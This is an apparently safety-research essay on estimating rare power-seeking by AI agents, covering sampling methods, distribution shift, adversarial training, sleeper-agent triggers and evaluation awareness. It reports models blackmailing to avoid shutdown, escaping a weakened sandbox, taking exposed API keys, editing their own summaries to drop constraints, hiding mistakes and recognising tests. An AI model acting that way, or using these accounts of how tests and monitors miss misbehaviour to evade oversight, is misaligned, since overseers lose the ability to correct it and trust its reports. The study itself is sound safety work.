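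Suppose an altered operations agent adds a key for itself in 20 percent of runs, and those runs have an average weight of 1/2,000. The estimate for the original agent is 0.2 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. In 500 runs, the altered agent would produce about 100 examples, while the original would probably produce none. The estimate may be too low if the original has a way of adding keys that the altered agent rarely uses.

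Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that small models that looked safe were often unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74 percent of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

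Small changes in wording greatly changed how likely the model was to answer harmfully. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings had a probability of 28 percent. An assessor who tests only one version of each task could therefore badly underestimate the risk, even with a very accurate estimate for that version.

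The method requires access to the model's weights. In these tests, another model classified which answers were harmful, and it could make mistakes. The tests covered only single questions and answers, but Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method to longer conversations by simulating the user. For the operations agent, someone would also have to simulate the company's servers.

### Outputs too rare to sample

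Importance sampling still needs an input to start from, and some failures have triggers that nobody knows to test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to estimate the probability of such a failure without finding an input that causes it.

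*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several methods on a simplified version of the problem. It estimated how often random inputs would make language models with one, two or four layers output a particular token (a word or part of a word). The models always chose their most likely token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. The target tokens appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion.

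Each method had a budget of about 65,000 runs of the model, and the researchers checked the results against about 4.3 billion runs. With 65,000 ordinary samples, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion token even once is less than 0.01 percent.

Some methods used importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the target token more likely, then corrected for having favored them. Others used activation extrapolation, which looks at the model's internal activity. One such method records this activity for n ordinary inputs and splits each recording into a part that favors the target token and a remainder. It then combines each favoring part with every remainder to get n² artificial examples, which need not correspond to any known input.

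Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This was somewhat discouraging for ARC, because importance sampling searches for inputs, which is unlikely to help if a model's trigger is well hidden.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same test and found a serious weakness in the input searches, which often found no examples of the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real assessor wouldn't know. The activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

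Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many examples of internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process. If it keeps one example in ten in each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is one in a billion. This method usually did best when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older activation method did better because it tended to overestimate.

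For power-seeking, a method that tends to overestimate the rate seems preferable. An estimate that is too high may lead a company to add unnecessary safeguards, but if a search misses the behavior and the company estimates the rate as zero, it could remove the safeguards it already has.

### Estimating from the weights alone

ARC has since turned to estimating a network's behavior from its structure, with as little sampling as possible. Its *Competing with sampling* illustrates the potential gain. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results. Estimating the catastrophe's probability directly would take about 10^18 samples. Butler and Finelli thought that experiments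 couldn't establish this kind of independence, but this approach would establish it by analyzing the network itself.

ARC calls such estimates "mechanistic" and requires that they be made without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on 100 tested inputs, ordinary sampling leads us to expect 1 on all other inputs. A mechanistic estimate counts only those 100 results unless something in the network's structure explains them. This would be valuable for assessing an agent that behaves well until a rare opportunity to seek power arises.

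The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026; a different Wu). A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple kind of neural network. The method starts with a known distribution of inputs and summarizes it by its averages, how its values vary together and how far it departs from a bell curve. It then calculates how each layer changes this summary, which gives an estimate of the average output without running any inputs through the network.

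The method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error of under 30 percent, using about as much computation as 5,700 ordinary samples. That many samples would usually include no examples of the rare event. But the networks had random weights, and the inputs followed a simple bell-curve distribution. Using the estimates to train a small network was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees hold only for random weights.

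Michael Winer, who co-wrote the paper, describes ARC's plan to watch a model's structure form during training, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure and has spent very little time on realistic inputs. An assessor can't use these methods on the operations agent today.

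### When later inputs differ from the tests

If an agent shows no power-seeking on a random sample of tasks, that result supports a conclusion only about tasks from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues forecast behavior over more inputs than they tested, but they also assume that those inputs come from the same distribution.

If a distribution shift adds no new inputs and makes none more than w times as frequent, the average rate of power-seeking can rise by at most a factor of w. Suppose the operations agent has completed 30 million tasks without seeking power, which is enough to conclude that it probably does so at most once a year. If logging outages then become 50 times as common and no other input becomes more common, that limit rises to 50 times a year.

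The tests set no limit on how often the agent will seek power on new kinds of inputs. If b is the upper limit from testing and s is the share of inputs that are new, the rate could be as high as s + (1 − s)b. Suppose the company runs 3,000 tests on dangerous inputs and the agent never seeks power, so b is 0.1 percent. The company then buys a competitor, and 5 percent of the dangerous inputs now come from the competitor's servers. The agent could seek power on all of these, so the limit rises from one event a year to about 51. Running another 30,000 of the old tests would barely change this limit.

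In Hilton's extreme example, tests using the correct date would reveal no misbehavior before 2032, but after that every input could be a trigger. Adversaries can cause equally sudden shifts.

The agent may also change during the test. If the company updated the operations agent every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does with its coding model, a test of 30 million real tasks would cover thousands of versions, and the result wouldn't strictly apply to the latest one. An assessor could argue that small updates rarely change an agent's behavior much, but would need separate evidence for that.

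Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probabilities during real use and updating the forecast as they change. This should help with gradual shifts, but it would be less useful if the shift were sudden or if the agent's first successful act of power-seeking let it alter the logs.

### Which standards a forecast can support

Good test results can directly support a limit on the average rate of power-seeking, whether the average is over all tasks or only over dangerous inputs. With enough tests, they also support a high-confidence bound on that rate, as long as the company states which distribution the bound covers.

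Carlsmith's practical alignment requires that an agent not seek power on any input it will actually receive. A forecast can also support a weaker, probabilistic form of this standard. If the aggregate risk of power-seeking over the coming year is 1 percent, the agent has a 99 percent chance of meeting the standard for that year. The forecast has to cover the inputs the agent will receive, and its uncertainty has to be small compared with 1 percent.

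No forecast of this kind can show that an agent is safe on every dangerous, possible or adversarial input. Despite its name, the worst-query risk describes only the worst of n inputs from a given distribution, and far worse inputs may exist that the distribution almost never produces. Tests can more easily show that an agent fails a strict standard, since one input with a high p(x) is enough.

How much testing a company needs depends on whether it can recover from a failure. If it can tolerate one serious event a year, 3,000 clean and realistic tests on dangerous inputs may be enough, provided that it repeats them after major updates and sends unfamiliar tasks to a person. If one event could destroy the company, it might want at most a 1 percent chance of any event in ten years. The agent will meet 10,000 dangerous inputs over those ten years, so it can fail on at most about one in a million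 of them. Showing this takes 3 million clean tests. At a minute each, 1,000 copies of the agent could finish the tests in about two days. It would be much harder to create 3 million dangerous situations that are realistic, differ from one another in the ways that matter and occur in the right proportions.

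## Reading test results from current agents

Nobody has published a test of an agent on 3 million dangerous situations. Published rates of overstepping by current agents come from much smaller and very different sets of inputs. They range from less than 0.01 percent to 96 percent, and much of that spread comes from the choice of inputs.

### Blackmail in staged dilemmas

The 96 percent comes from a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", in which Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies. The Decoder's *Blackmail becomes go-to strategy for AI models facing shutdown* describes how each model worked as an email agent in a simulated company, with access to sensitive data and nobody checking its messages. In one scenario, the model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 96 percent of the time in a text-only version.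 GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so 80 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. Blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down is an attempt to keep influence that nobody granted, so it counts as power-seeking.

The 96 percent is an estimate of p(x), the elicitation probability, for one input. Converting it to a rate for ordinary use requires multiplying it by D(x), the share of real tasks that look like this, which the study didn't measure. If one of the operations agent's 10 million tasks a year looked like this, we would expect about one case of blackmail a year from such tasks. If one task in a billion did, we would expect about one a century. The researchers built the scenario to include both a threat to the model and a secret it could use, which a real inbox would rarely contain together.

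The result is much more useful for judging models against worst-case standards than average-case ones, since a model can fail a worst-case standard on a single input. The behavior also didn't depend on one exact set of emails. Many models still chose blackmail when the company was simply replacing them for performance reasons. Telling them not to use people's personal affairs as leverage made harmful behavior less common but didn't eliminate it. The models mostly behaved safely only when there was no threat and no conflict with their goals.

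In another scenario, the models had a goal such as protecting American interests and could send secret company plans to a competitor. Every model sometimes did this, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the lowest rate, at 4 percent. This is a serious betrayal, but it isn't clearly power-seeking, since the model gains no access or resources. An assessor measuring the rate of power-seeking therefore can't just use a study's total for all misaligned behavior.

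*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents follow-up case studies of newer models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling and coaching whistleblowers. The case studies show that models still fail in staged situations a year later, but they can't measure how often.

### Escaping from a weakened sandbox

More recent tests use many scenarios instead of a few. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and a model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping, so a well-behaved agent would usually have had to give up and report that it couldn't finish.

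Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios. The rate was 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, 5.1 percent for Sonnet 5.5, 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

In 1,800 scenarios, 3.1 percent is about 56 cases and 39 percent is about 700. If the scenarios are independent, chance could move the 3.1 percent figure by about 0.8 percentage points either way. We therefore can't say that Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5, but the improvement over Mythos 5 is far too large to be due to chance. The uncertainty would be greater if many of the scenarios were variations on a few tasks.

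These rates can help a company check whether an agent meets an average-case standard for dangerous inputs. The operations agent receives 1,000 such inputs a year. It would overstep on 390 of them at Mythos 5's rate and on 31 at Mythos 5.2's rate. The second figure is much lower, but a company that allowed only one event a year would still have to reject the agent.

The rates might not carry over in practice. Few real tasks are impossible without breaking a rule, so an agent might overstep less often. But the test mostly measures how far a model will go to finish its task, so it could miss an agent that seeks lasting access. Such an agent might ignore a stray file in a sandbox and still take a hidden administrator's key.

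An average of 3.1 percent could also come from two different kinds of agent. One might have a 3.1 percent chance of escaping in every scenario, and the other might always escape in 56 scenarios and never in the rest. Anthropic could tell them apart by running each scenario 100 times. If the escapes were concentrated in 56 scenarios, a company could look for what those scenarios had in common and keep such tasks away from the agent.

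Government testers have found similar behavior by accident. UK AISI, the British institute behind the debate safety case, once misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. UK AISI treats its published cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated check may miss some attempts.

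*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of research. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs, since even 300 runs without sabotage would only put the sabotage rate below about 1 percent.

OpenAI published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. The models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. These omissions make an agent's work harder to check, though they aren't power-seeking.

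### Rates in real use

In real use, inputs arrive in their natural proportions, so nobody has to choose them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that unwanted actions, such as working with checks disabled, occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored. The model took these actions to finish the user's task and showed no sign of an independent goal. The reported rate is one of the few published figures that resemble r, the average rate over the deployment distribution, although it covers only the work that Anthropic monitored.

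The figure is less reassuring than it looks. A completion is a single response from a model, and an agent may need dozens to finish one task. If the operations agent needed 50, it would produce 500 million completions a year, and a rate just under 0.01 percent would mean almost 50,000 unwanted actions. An agent that takes every dangerous option could also have an overall rate this low if such options are rare. The actions' purpose and potential harm matter more here than the rate.

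Real use can also reveal problems that tests miss. Anthropic saw the most worrying behavior from early versions of Claude Mythos Preview while its staff were using the model in complex settings, not during tests. But staff mostly give a model ordinary work, so a few months of internal use may include no strange or extreme situations.

### Incidents without a denominator

In September 2026, OpenAI published reports on six incidents. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that the company had found all six during training or evaluation over the previous months. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes them one by one:

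- An unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its own work, adding instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing.
- GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during training to cover up mistakes or misaligned behavior.
- A model that was looking for a company's earnings searched for exposed API keys (passwords that programs use) and used them without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up.
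- A model worked out an answer about the sizes of lakes, and the user wanted a source. The model uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it, without telling the user.
- Several models used a software repository as a message board to share information.
- Agents working together shared files through a public website, although the task allowed only local files.

The stolen keys are the clearest case of power-seeking, because the model gained access that nobody had granted. The model that told itself to ignore its constraints is harder to classify, because it gained no new access but was trying to free its later work from limits people had set. Inventing earnings figures and hiding mistakes are dishonest, but they aren't power-seeking unless the model does them to gain or keep something.

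OpenAI warns that the reports are individual instances and don't reflect how often its models misbehave. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many times the models could have done the same thing. The 27 edits would be a rate of 2.7 percent if they came from 1,000 runs, but about one in 3.7 million if they came from 100 million. Any employee can flag a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, and an analyst quoted by ABC News points out that the process is internal and voluntary. More reports next year might therefore mean only that employees had become better at reporting.

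Even without a rate, we can say the model that took the keys isn't practically PS-aligned in Carlsmith's sense, if the standard includes inputs from training and evaluation. Incidents also help an assessor find dangerous inputs. At least two of these incidents began with an ordinary obstacle. In one, the model couldn't find figures, and in the other, an answer had no source to cite. An assessor could build hundreds of variations on each and measure how often an agent oversteps.

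### When the agent knows it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might appear harmless in a test and act differently once deployed.

Suppose an agent suspects a test in a share a of the test cases. It oversteps at a rate p₁ when it suspects a test and p₂ when it doesn't. Then

tested average = a · p₁ + (1 − a) · p₂.

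If the agent never suspects a test in real use, its deployed average is p₂. If p₁ is 1 percent, p₂ is 10 percent and a is 80 percent, the tested average on dangerous inputs is 2.8 percent. A company would then expect 28 events a year from the operations agent but get 100. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 2.8 percent more precisely. If a newer version recognized 96 percent of tests, its tested average would fall to about 1.4 percent, and it would look twice as safe even though its behavior in real use hadn't changed.

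Models recognize many tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute figures showing that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. The model said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Counting only the cases in which the model mentioned a test would therefore greatly underestimate how often it recognizes one. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

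A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility, so Anthropic tries to measure whether awareness affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each conversation from an automated audit. A judge then scores the conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test contributed to a concrete choice. The table compares the share of audit conversations that scored 6 or more with the results of the sandbox tests.

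| Model | Took credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Awareness of a test affected a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

The sandbox rate for Opus 5.5 is about a sixth of the rate for Mythos 5.1, while their awareness scores are almost the same. This suggests that awareness doesn't explain most of the improvement, but the evidence is weak because the two columns come from different tests, and a model may find a sandbox easier to recognize than an audit conversation.

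cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't report how awareness changes the behavior of Mythos 5.2, or even in which direction. Awareness could make a tested rate too high as well as too low. A model that thinks it is in an exercise may break rules that it would respect on a real company's servers, because it expects no real harm. In the blackmail study, though, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved much more often when it believed the situation was real.

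Researchers can investigate this by changing how aware a model is that it is being tested. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and repeated its audits. The model became somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is the most direct evidence here that awareness wasn't hiding much power-seeking. However, Anthropic didn't use the technique in its most realistic audits, and it has no direct evidence that the technique would reveal power-seeking that appears only in realistic situations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise reports that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

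A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), found a clearer effect. The researchers trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13 percent of the time before the training and 0.4 percent afterward. At 0.4 percent, the operations agent would still act covertly on about four dangerous inputs a year. The researchers also found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested, so they couldn't rule out that this awareness caused part of the drop.

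A model could also pass tests without recognizing them by misbehaving very rarely and at random. To test this, Anthropic asked several models to take a harmless action at a specific low rate. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 managed it when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, such as a random string, or a method for producing it. Mythos Preview was worse at it. In more realistic conditions, none of the models took the action at all. As of April 2026, these models therefore probably couldn't use this strategy, although Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had done badly on purpose.

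### How Anthropic reaches a verdict

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview combines such results into one judgment. It leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. In the cases that remain, a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds, so the company assesses attempts and success separately. It does this for six ways the model could do serious damage, such as copying itself out of the company or corrupting the training data of later models.

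The report calls Mythos Preview Anthropic's best-aligned model so far, but Anthropic also thinks it probably poses a greater alignment risk than any earlier model. Mythos Preview is more capable than its predecessors, and Anthropic's staff use it more widely and with less supervision. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

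Suppose a company's older agent meets 1,000 dangerous inputs a year and oversteps on 2 percent of them, which makes 20 events. A newer agent oversteps on only 1 percent, but the company trusts it with more work, so it meets 5,000 dangerous inputs and causes 50 events. If the newer agent's greater ability makes each event twice as harmful, it causes five times as much total harm as the older one. The newer agent would therefore do better under a limit on the rate per dangerous input but worse under a limit on total harm.

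Some of the evidence in the report was unfavorable. Mythos Preview sometimes took excessive measures to finish a difficult task, and early versions seemed in rare cases to cover this up. An early version told to maximize profit in a simulated business was much more aggressive than Opus 4.6. When an outside partner gave another early version a research project that an AI had already begun to undermine, it was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue undermining it. Anthropic considered both results relevant but noted that neither situation closely matched the six threats. It judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

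The company also admits that it didn't know how much risk the model posed when it first let staff use it. It found errors in its training, evaluation and security, which it considered acceptable for this model but not for much more capable ones. These admissions make the report more credible, but they show that an earlier verdict was based on incomplete evidence.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that another new model, Opus 5, was its most aligned so far on its automated audit. A developer's audit scores can improve while its estimate of the overall risk rises.

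Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the argument as eight claims. One is that severe misalignment across most of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Another is that, if it did go unnoticed, Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Much of the case therefore depends on whether the tests would have caught such misalignment. The report also lists limitations: evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and misalignment that appears only on some inputs may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

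For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated this argument instead of starting again. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi notes that the model's greater abilities weakened several of the claims, but that Anthropic thought its conclusions had more support than they needed and kept the risk at "low". thezvi tentatively agrees with the verdict but worries that a developer who checks only whether each change is small may keep relying on an argument after many small changes have made it unsound.

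"Low" also isn't a number, so nobody can use it to check whether an agent meets a numerical limit ε, or work out how many events a year "low" allows. It is closest to a confident bound on total harm, with both the bound and the confidence expressed in words. That may be the most honest way to express a judgment based on such varied evidence.

A company also can't assume that a developer's risk assessment covers the company's own use of a model. Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview mainly covered use within Anthropic, where the model had no permission to manage access controls. The operations agent manages accounts and replaces administrators' keys, so the company would have to assess the risk from those tasks itself.

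## Training an agent against its worst inputs

In adversarial training, a developer searches for inputs on which an agent fails, such as by seeking power, trains the agent to behave well on them, and then searches for more. The developer hopes that the agent will eventually behave well even on inputs that nobody has tried.

### Minimizing the maximum

Let p_θ(x) be the elicitation probability of input x for an agent with weights θ. Training that discourages power-seeking only on ordinary tasks looks for the weights that minimize the average rate:

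min over θ of Σ D(x) · p_θ(x).

Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimize the worst rate:

min over θ of [max over x in C of p_θ(x)].

Here C is the set of inputs that an adversary can choose. During training, the adversary works for the developer and searches for the input on which the current agent is most likely to seek power. The developer then changes the weights to make power-seeking on that input less likely. Of the two operations agents compared earlier, agent B does better under the first formula because its average rate is lower, but agent A does better under the second because its worst rate is one in 10,000, compared with one in 10 for B.

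An agent that did nothing would score perfectly on both formulas, so a developer also has to reward useful work. Lowering the worst rate can make an agent less useful.

Nobody can calculate the maximum for a large language model, so developers approximate it with a loop:

1. Search: people, programs or other models look for inputs on which the agent seeks power.
2. Label: someone checks whether the agent really did seek power on each one.
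3. Retrain: the developer trains the agent on these inputs, mixed with ordinary tasks so that it doesn't forget its job.
4. Repeat: the search starts again, this time against the retrained agent.

The worst input the search finds gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. If the search finds nothing with a p(x) above 1 percent, the agent may be safe on all of C, or the search may have been too weak. Only a proof that covers every input in C, which is the aim of formal verification, could show that the agent is safe on all of them.

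### An early attempt at "never"

Redwood Research tried this loop on a language model in 2022. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler describes the goal as a system that never fails in one particular way, whatever input it gets. The model had to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with one more sentence in which no character was injured. A fictional injury was a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe.

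In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a second model to filter descriptions of injury out of a story-writing model's output, without changing the story-writing model. They started with about 166,000 labeled examples, then attacked the filter in three rounds. Contractors first wrote passages describing injuries that the filter missed, which added 1,492 training examples. GPT-3 then paraphrased such passages to make about 12,500 more. In the last round, contractors produced another 4,904 using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score and suggested replacements.

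| | Before the three rounds | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed on ordinary excerpts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Three rounds of adversarial training made the filter about twice as hard to beat, but the ordinary test (first row) couldn't detect any improvement.

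The filter was still far from never failing. At 26 minutes per failure, ten people working a 40-hour week would find more than 900. The stricter threshold that the researchers chose for actual use, roughly 0.2 percent, would have stopped some of these, because the tool accepted any injury that the filter scored below 5 percent. The remaining failures were also milder on average. The worst in a small sample from the original filter revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst from the final one only implied that someone's father was dead. But when the researchers attacked the final filter themselves, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had. The doubled search times therefore measure the filter's resistance to those contractors, and a more skillful attacker might do much better.

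Labeling would be harder for the operations agent. Most readers can tell whether a sentence describes someone being injured, but an administrator may not notice one extra key among hundreds. If the labelers miss half of the hidden keys and mark those tasks as successes, the loop will train the agent to hide keys in ways the labelers miss.

### Why the search may never finish

In 2018, Christiano gave a reason to expect any search for failures to miss some. Suppose it takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. A year of searching would find 23 failures, and 1,000 times as much computation would find only ten more. Because the world is far more complex than any training procedure, the agent would eventually fail in ways the search hadn't found. The developer also wouldn't know when to stop searching, since a month without a new failure could mean that none are left or that the next one takes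 two months to find.

The formula is an illustration, and real searches may slow down less sharply. In Redwood's experiment, the time needed to find each failure only doubled after almost 19,000 adversarial examples. But many of those examples were variations on the same few tricks, so if N is the number of kinds of failure rather than the number of examples, the slowdown could be closer to what Christiano describes.

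Some of the best evidence comes from the board game Go, which programs play far better than any person. In 2022 KataGo, the strongest open-source program, lost 97 percent of its games against an adversary that amateurs can beat. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger KataGo didn't recognize. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The first was one that KataGo's developer had already tried, adding positions from this attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining. For the third, they built a new program with a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

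| Defense | Losses to attacks already known | Losses to a new or adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions | None | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few percent | 81% |
| A different neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The adversary that beat the first defense needed only 8 percent of the computation used for that defense, and the one that beat the second needed less than 5 percent. Most of the new attacks used the same basic trick with a ring of a slightly different shape. People found these versions about equally easy to defend against, but what the program learned from one didn't transfer to the next.

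The retraining did help. When the program that had been through nine rounds examined eight times as many possibilities before each move, the new attack's success rate fell from 81 to 4 percent, though another adversary still won 42 percent of games when the program examined far more. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took relatively little computation, while finding the attacks took 18 times as much as the retraining. They suggest that training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

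The attackers couldn't see KataGo's weights, but they could query it as often as they liked. Someone who wants to attack the operations agent could practice in the same way by buying access to the same underlying model. But KataGo lost because it misjudged the position, which is a benign failure, and Christiano never expected training to eliminate those. The Go results are therefore strong evidence that fixing one failure may leave similar ones in place, but weaker evidence that an agent will keep a hidden inclination to seek power.

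### Triggers that stay hidden

In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behavior persisted through standard safety training and even adversarial training, which in some cases taught the models to recognize their triggers better.

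For example, suppose the operations agent adds a key for itself when a ticket number ends in 7777, and sometimes also when it ends in 777. A search would find tickets ending in 777 ten times as often. If the developer trains the agent only on those tickets, it may learn to add the key only for 7777. The agent would then look much safer in tests but be just as dangerous when a ticket ends in 7777.

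The researchers planted the behavior themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such models. But it undermines the argument that safety training guarantees a safe model.

Christiano is hopeful mainly because a malign failure takes skill. Training improves a model's results through small adjustments, so a part of the model that never does anything in training can't become skillful. An agent that competently takes over a server must be using abilities it practiced on ordinary tasks, under conditions that lead it to use them differently. The operations agent, for example, learns to install keys and predict what the logs will record because its job requires both.

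Christiano illustrates this with aliens who breed people to solve math problems. If the aliens only check the answers, they may conclude that people always do the work faithfully. If the aliens could look inside people's heads, they might find that people cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

If this is right, a developer might only need to study how the agent works on common inputs, without finding the rare one, and notice that its good behavior depends on, say, the logs being on. But this helps only a developer who can understand the agent's internal activity, since its actions on common inputs look fine. The argument is also less useful for an agent with very general skills. If the agent has learned to plan almost anything, nearly every malign plan uses abilities from training, and knowing this hardly narrows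 the search. Christiano himself calls the argument extremely subtle.

### Describing an input nobody can build

Some triggers are practically impossible to produce in a test. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that someone made by multiplying two large primes, and nobody has published those primes. Suppose the operations agent behaves perfectly until it sees them. It can check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but the developer can't create the trigger without factoring the number. If someone publishes the primes years later, the agent may come across them in a file.

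Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task, so that it may describe such an input without constructing it. The description here would be "an input that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". In 2019 Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. An overseer judges each description α, and the training penalty is roughly

max over α of P(α) · P(power-seeking | α).

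P(α) is the share of the agent's real inputs that fit the description, and the second factor is the chance that the agent would seek power on such an input. Suppose the overseer expects one task in 10 million to contain the primes and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the agent would seek power on such a task. The product is 0.9 in 10 million, or about one instance of power-seeking a year for the operations agent. Training can then penalize this behavior even though nobody has seen it.

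If the overseer's two estimates are right, their product can't exceed the agent's true average rate of power-seeking, because it counts only failures that fit one description. It equals the true rate if the description covers every input on which the agent would seek power. Hubinger's version therefore uses a worst-case search to estimate an average over the deployment distribution. A trigger that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the penalty, however bad its effect, unless the developer gives more weight to worse outcomes.

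Weighting by P(α) deals with another problem. If every description were allowed and counted equally, the adversary could always propose "an input that would make the agent seek power", and even a very good agent would fail. Christiano wanted to rule such descriptions out. Hubinger allows them but weights them by their probability of coming true, which should be close to zero for a good agent. The overseer then has to estimate how likely such inputs are, which the adversary did not have to do.

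For the RSA-2048 agent, judging P(α) means forecasting whether someone will publish the primes and whether the agent will receive them. This is difficult, but people make similar forecasts about other events. Judging the second factor is much harder. The developer can't measure it by running the agent on a made-up pair of primes, since the agent would multiply them and find that the product isn't RSA-2048. The overseer would have to find the part of the agent that does this check and work out what the agent would do if the check succeeded. That requires knowing which facts the agent's decisions depend on and what it is trying to achieve.

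The overseer can start out unsure whether an agent is dangerous and approve only agents it understands well enough to rule the danger out, so an agent that nobody understands would fail by default. In Hubinger's view, the hardest condition to meet is that developers can find a good agent that is also transparent enough to pass. Researchers can't yet explain even modest examples of learned structure in neural networks, so today's leading models would probably all fail a strict version of this check.

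Hubinger imagines the overseer as a person helped by a copy of the model, because an unaided person may not understand the model. If the model has a hidden aim, its copy may share that aim and protect it. Hubinger suggests relying on an earlier version that the developer has good reason to trust, and going back through saved versions to find where a problem began.

### Whether to train on the check

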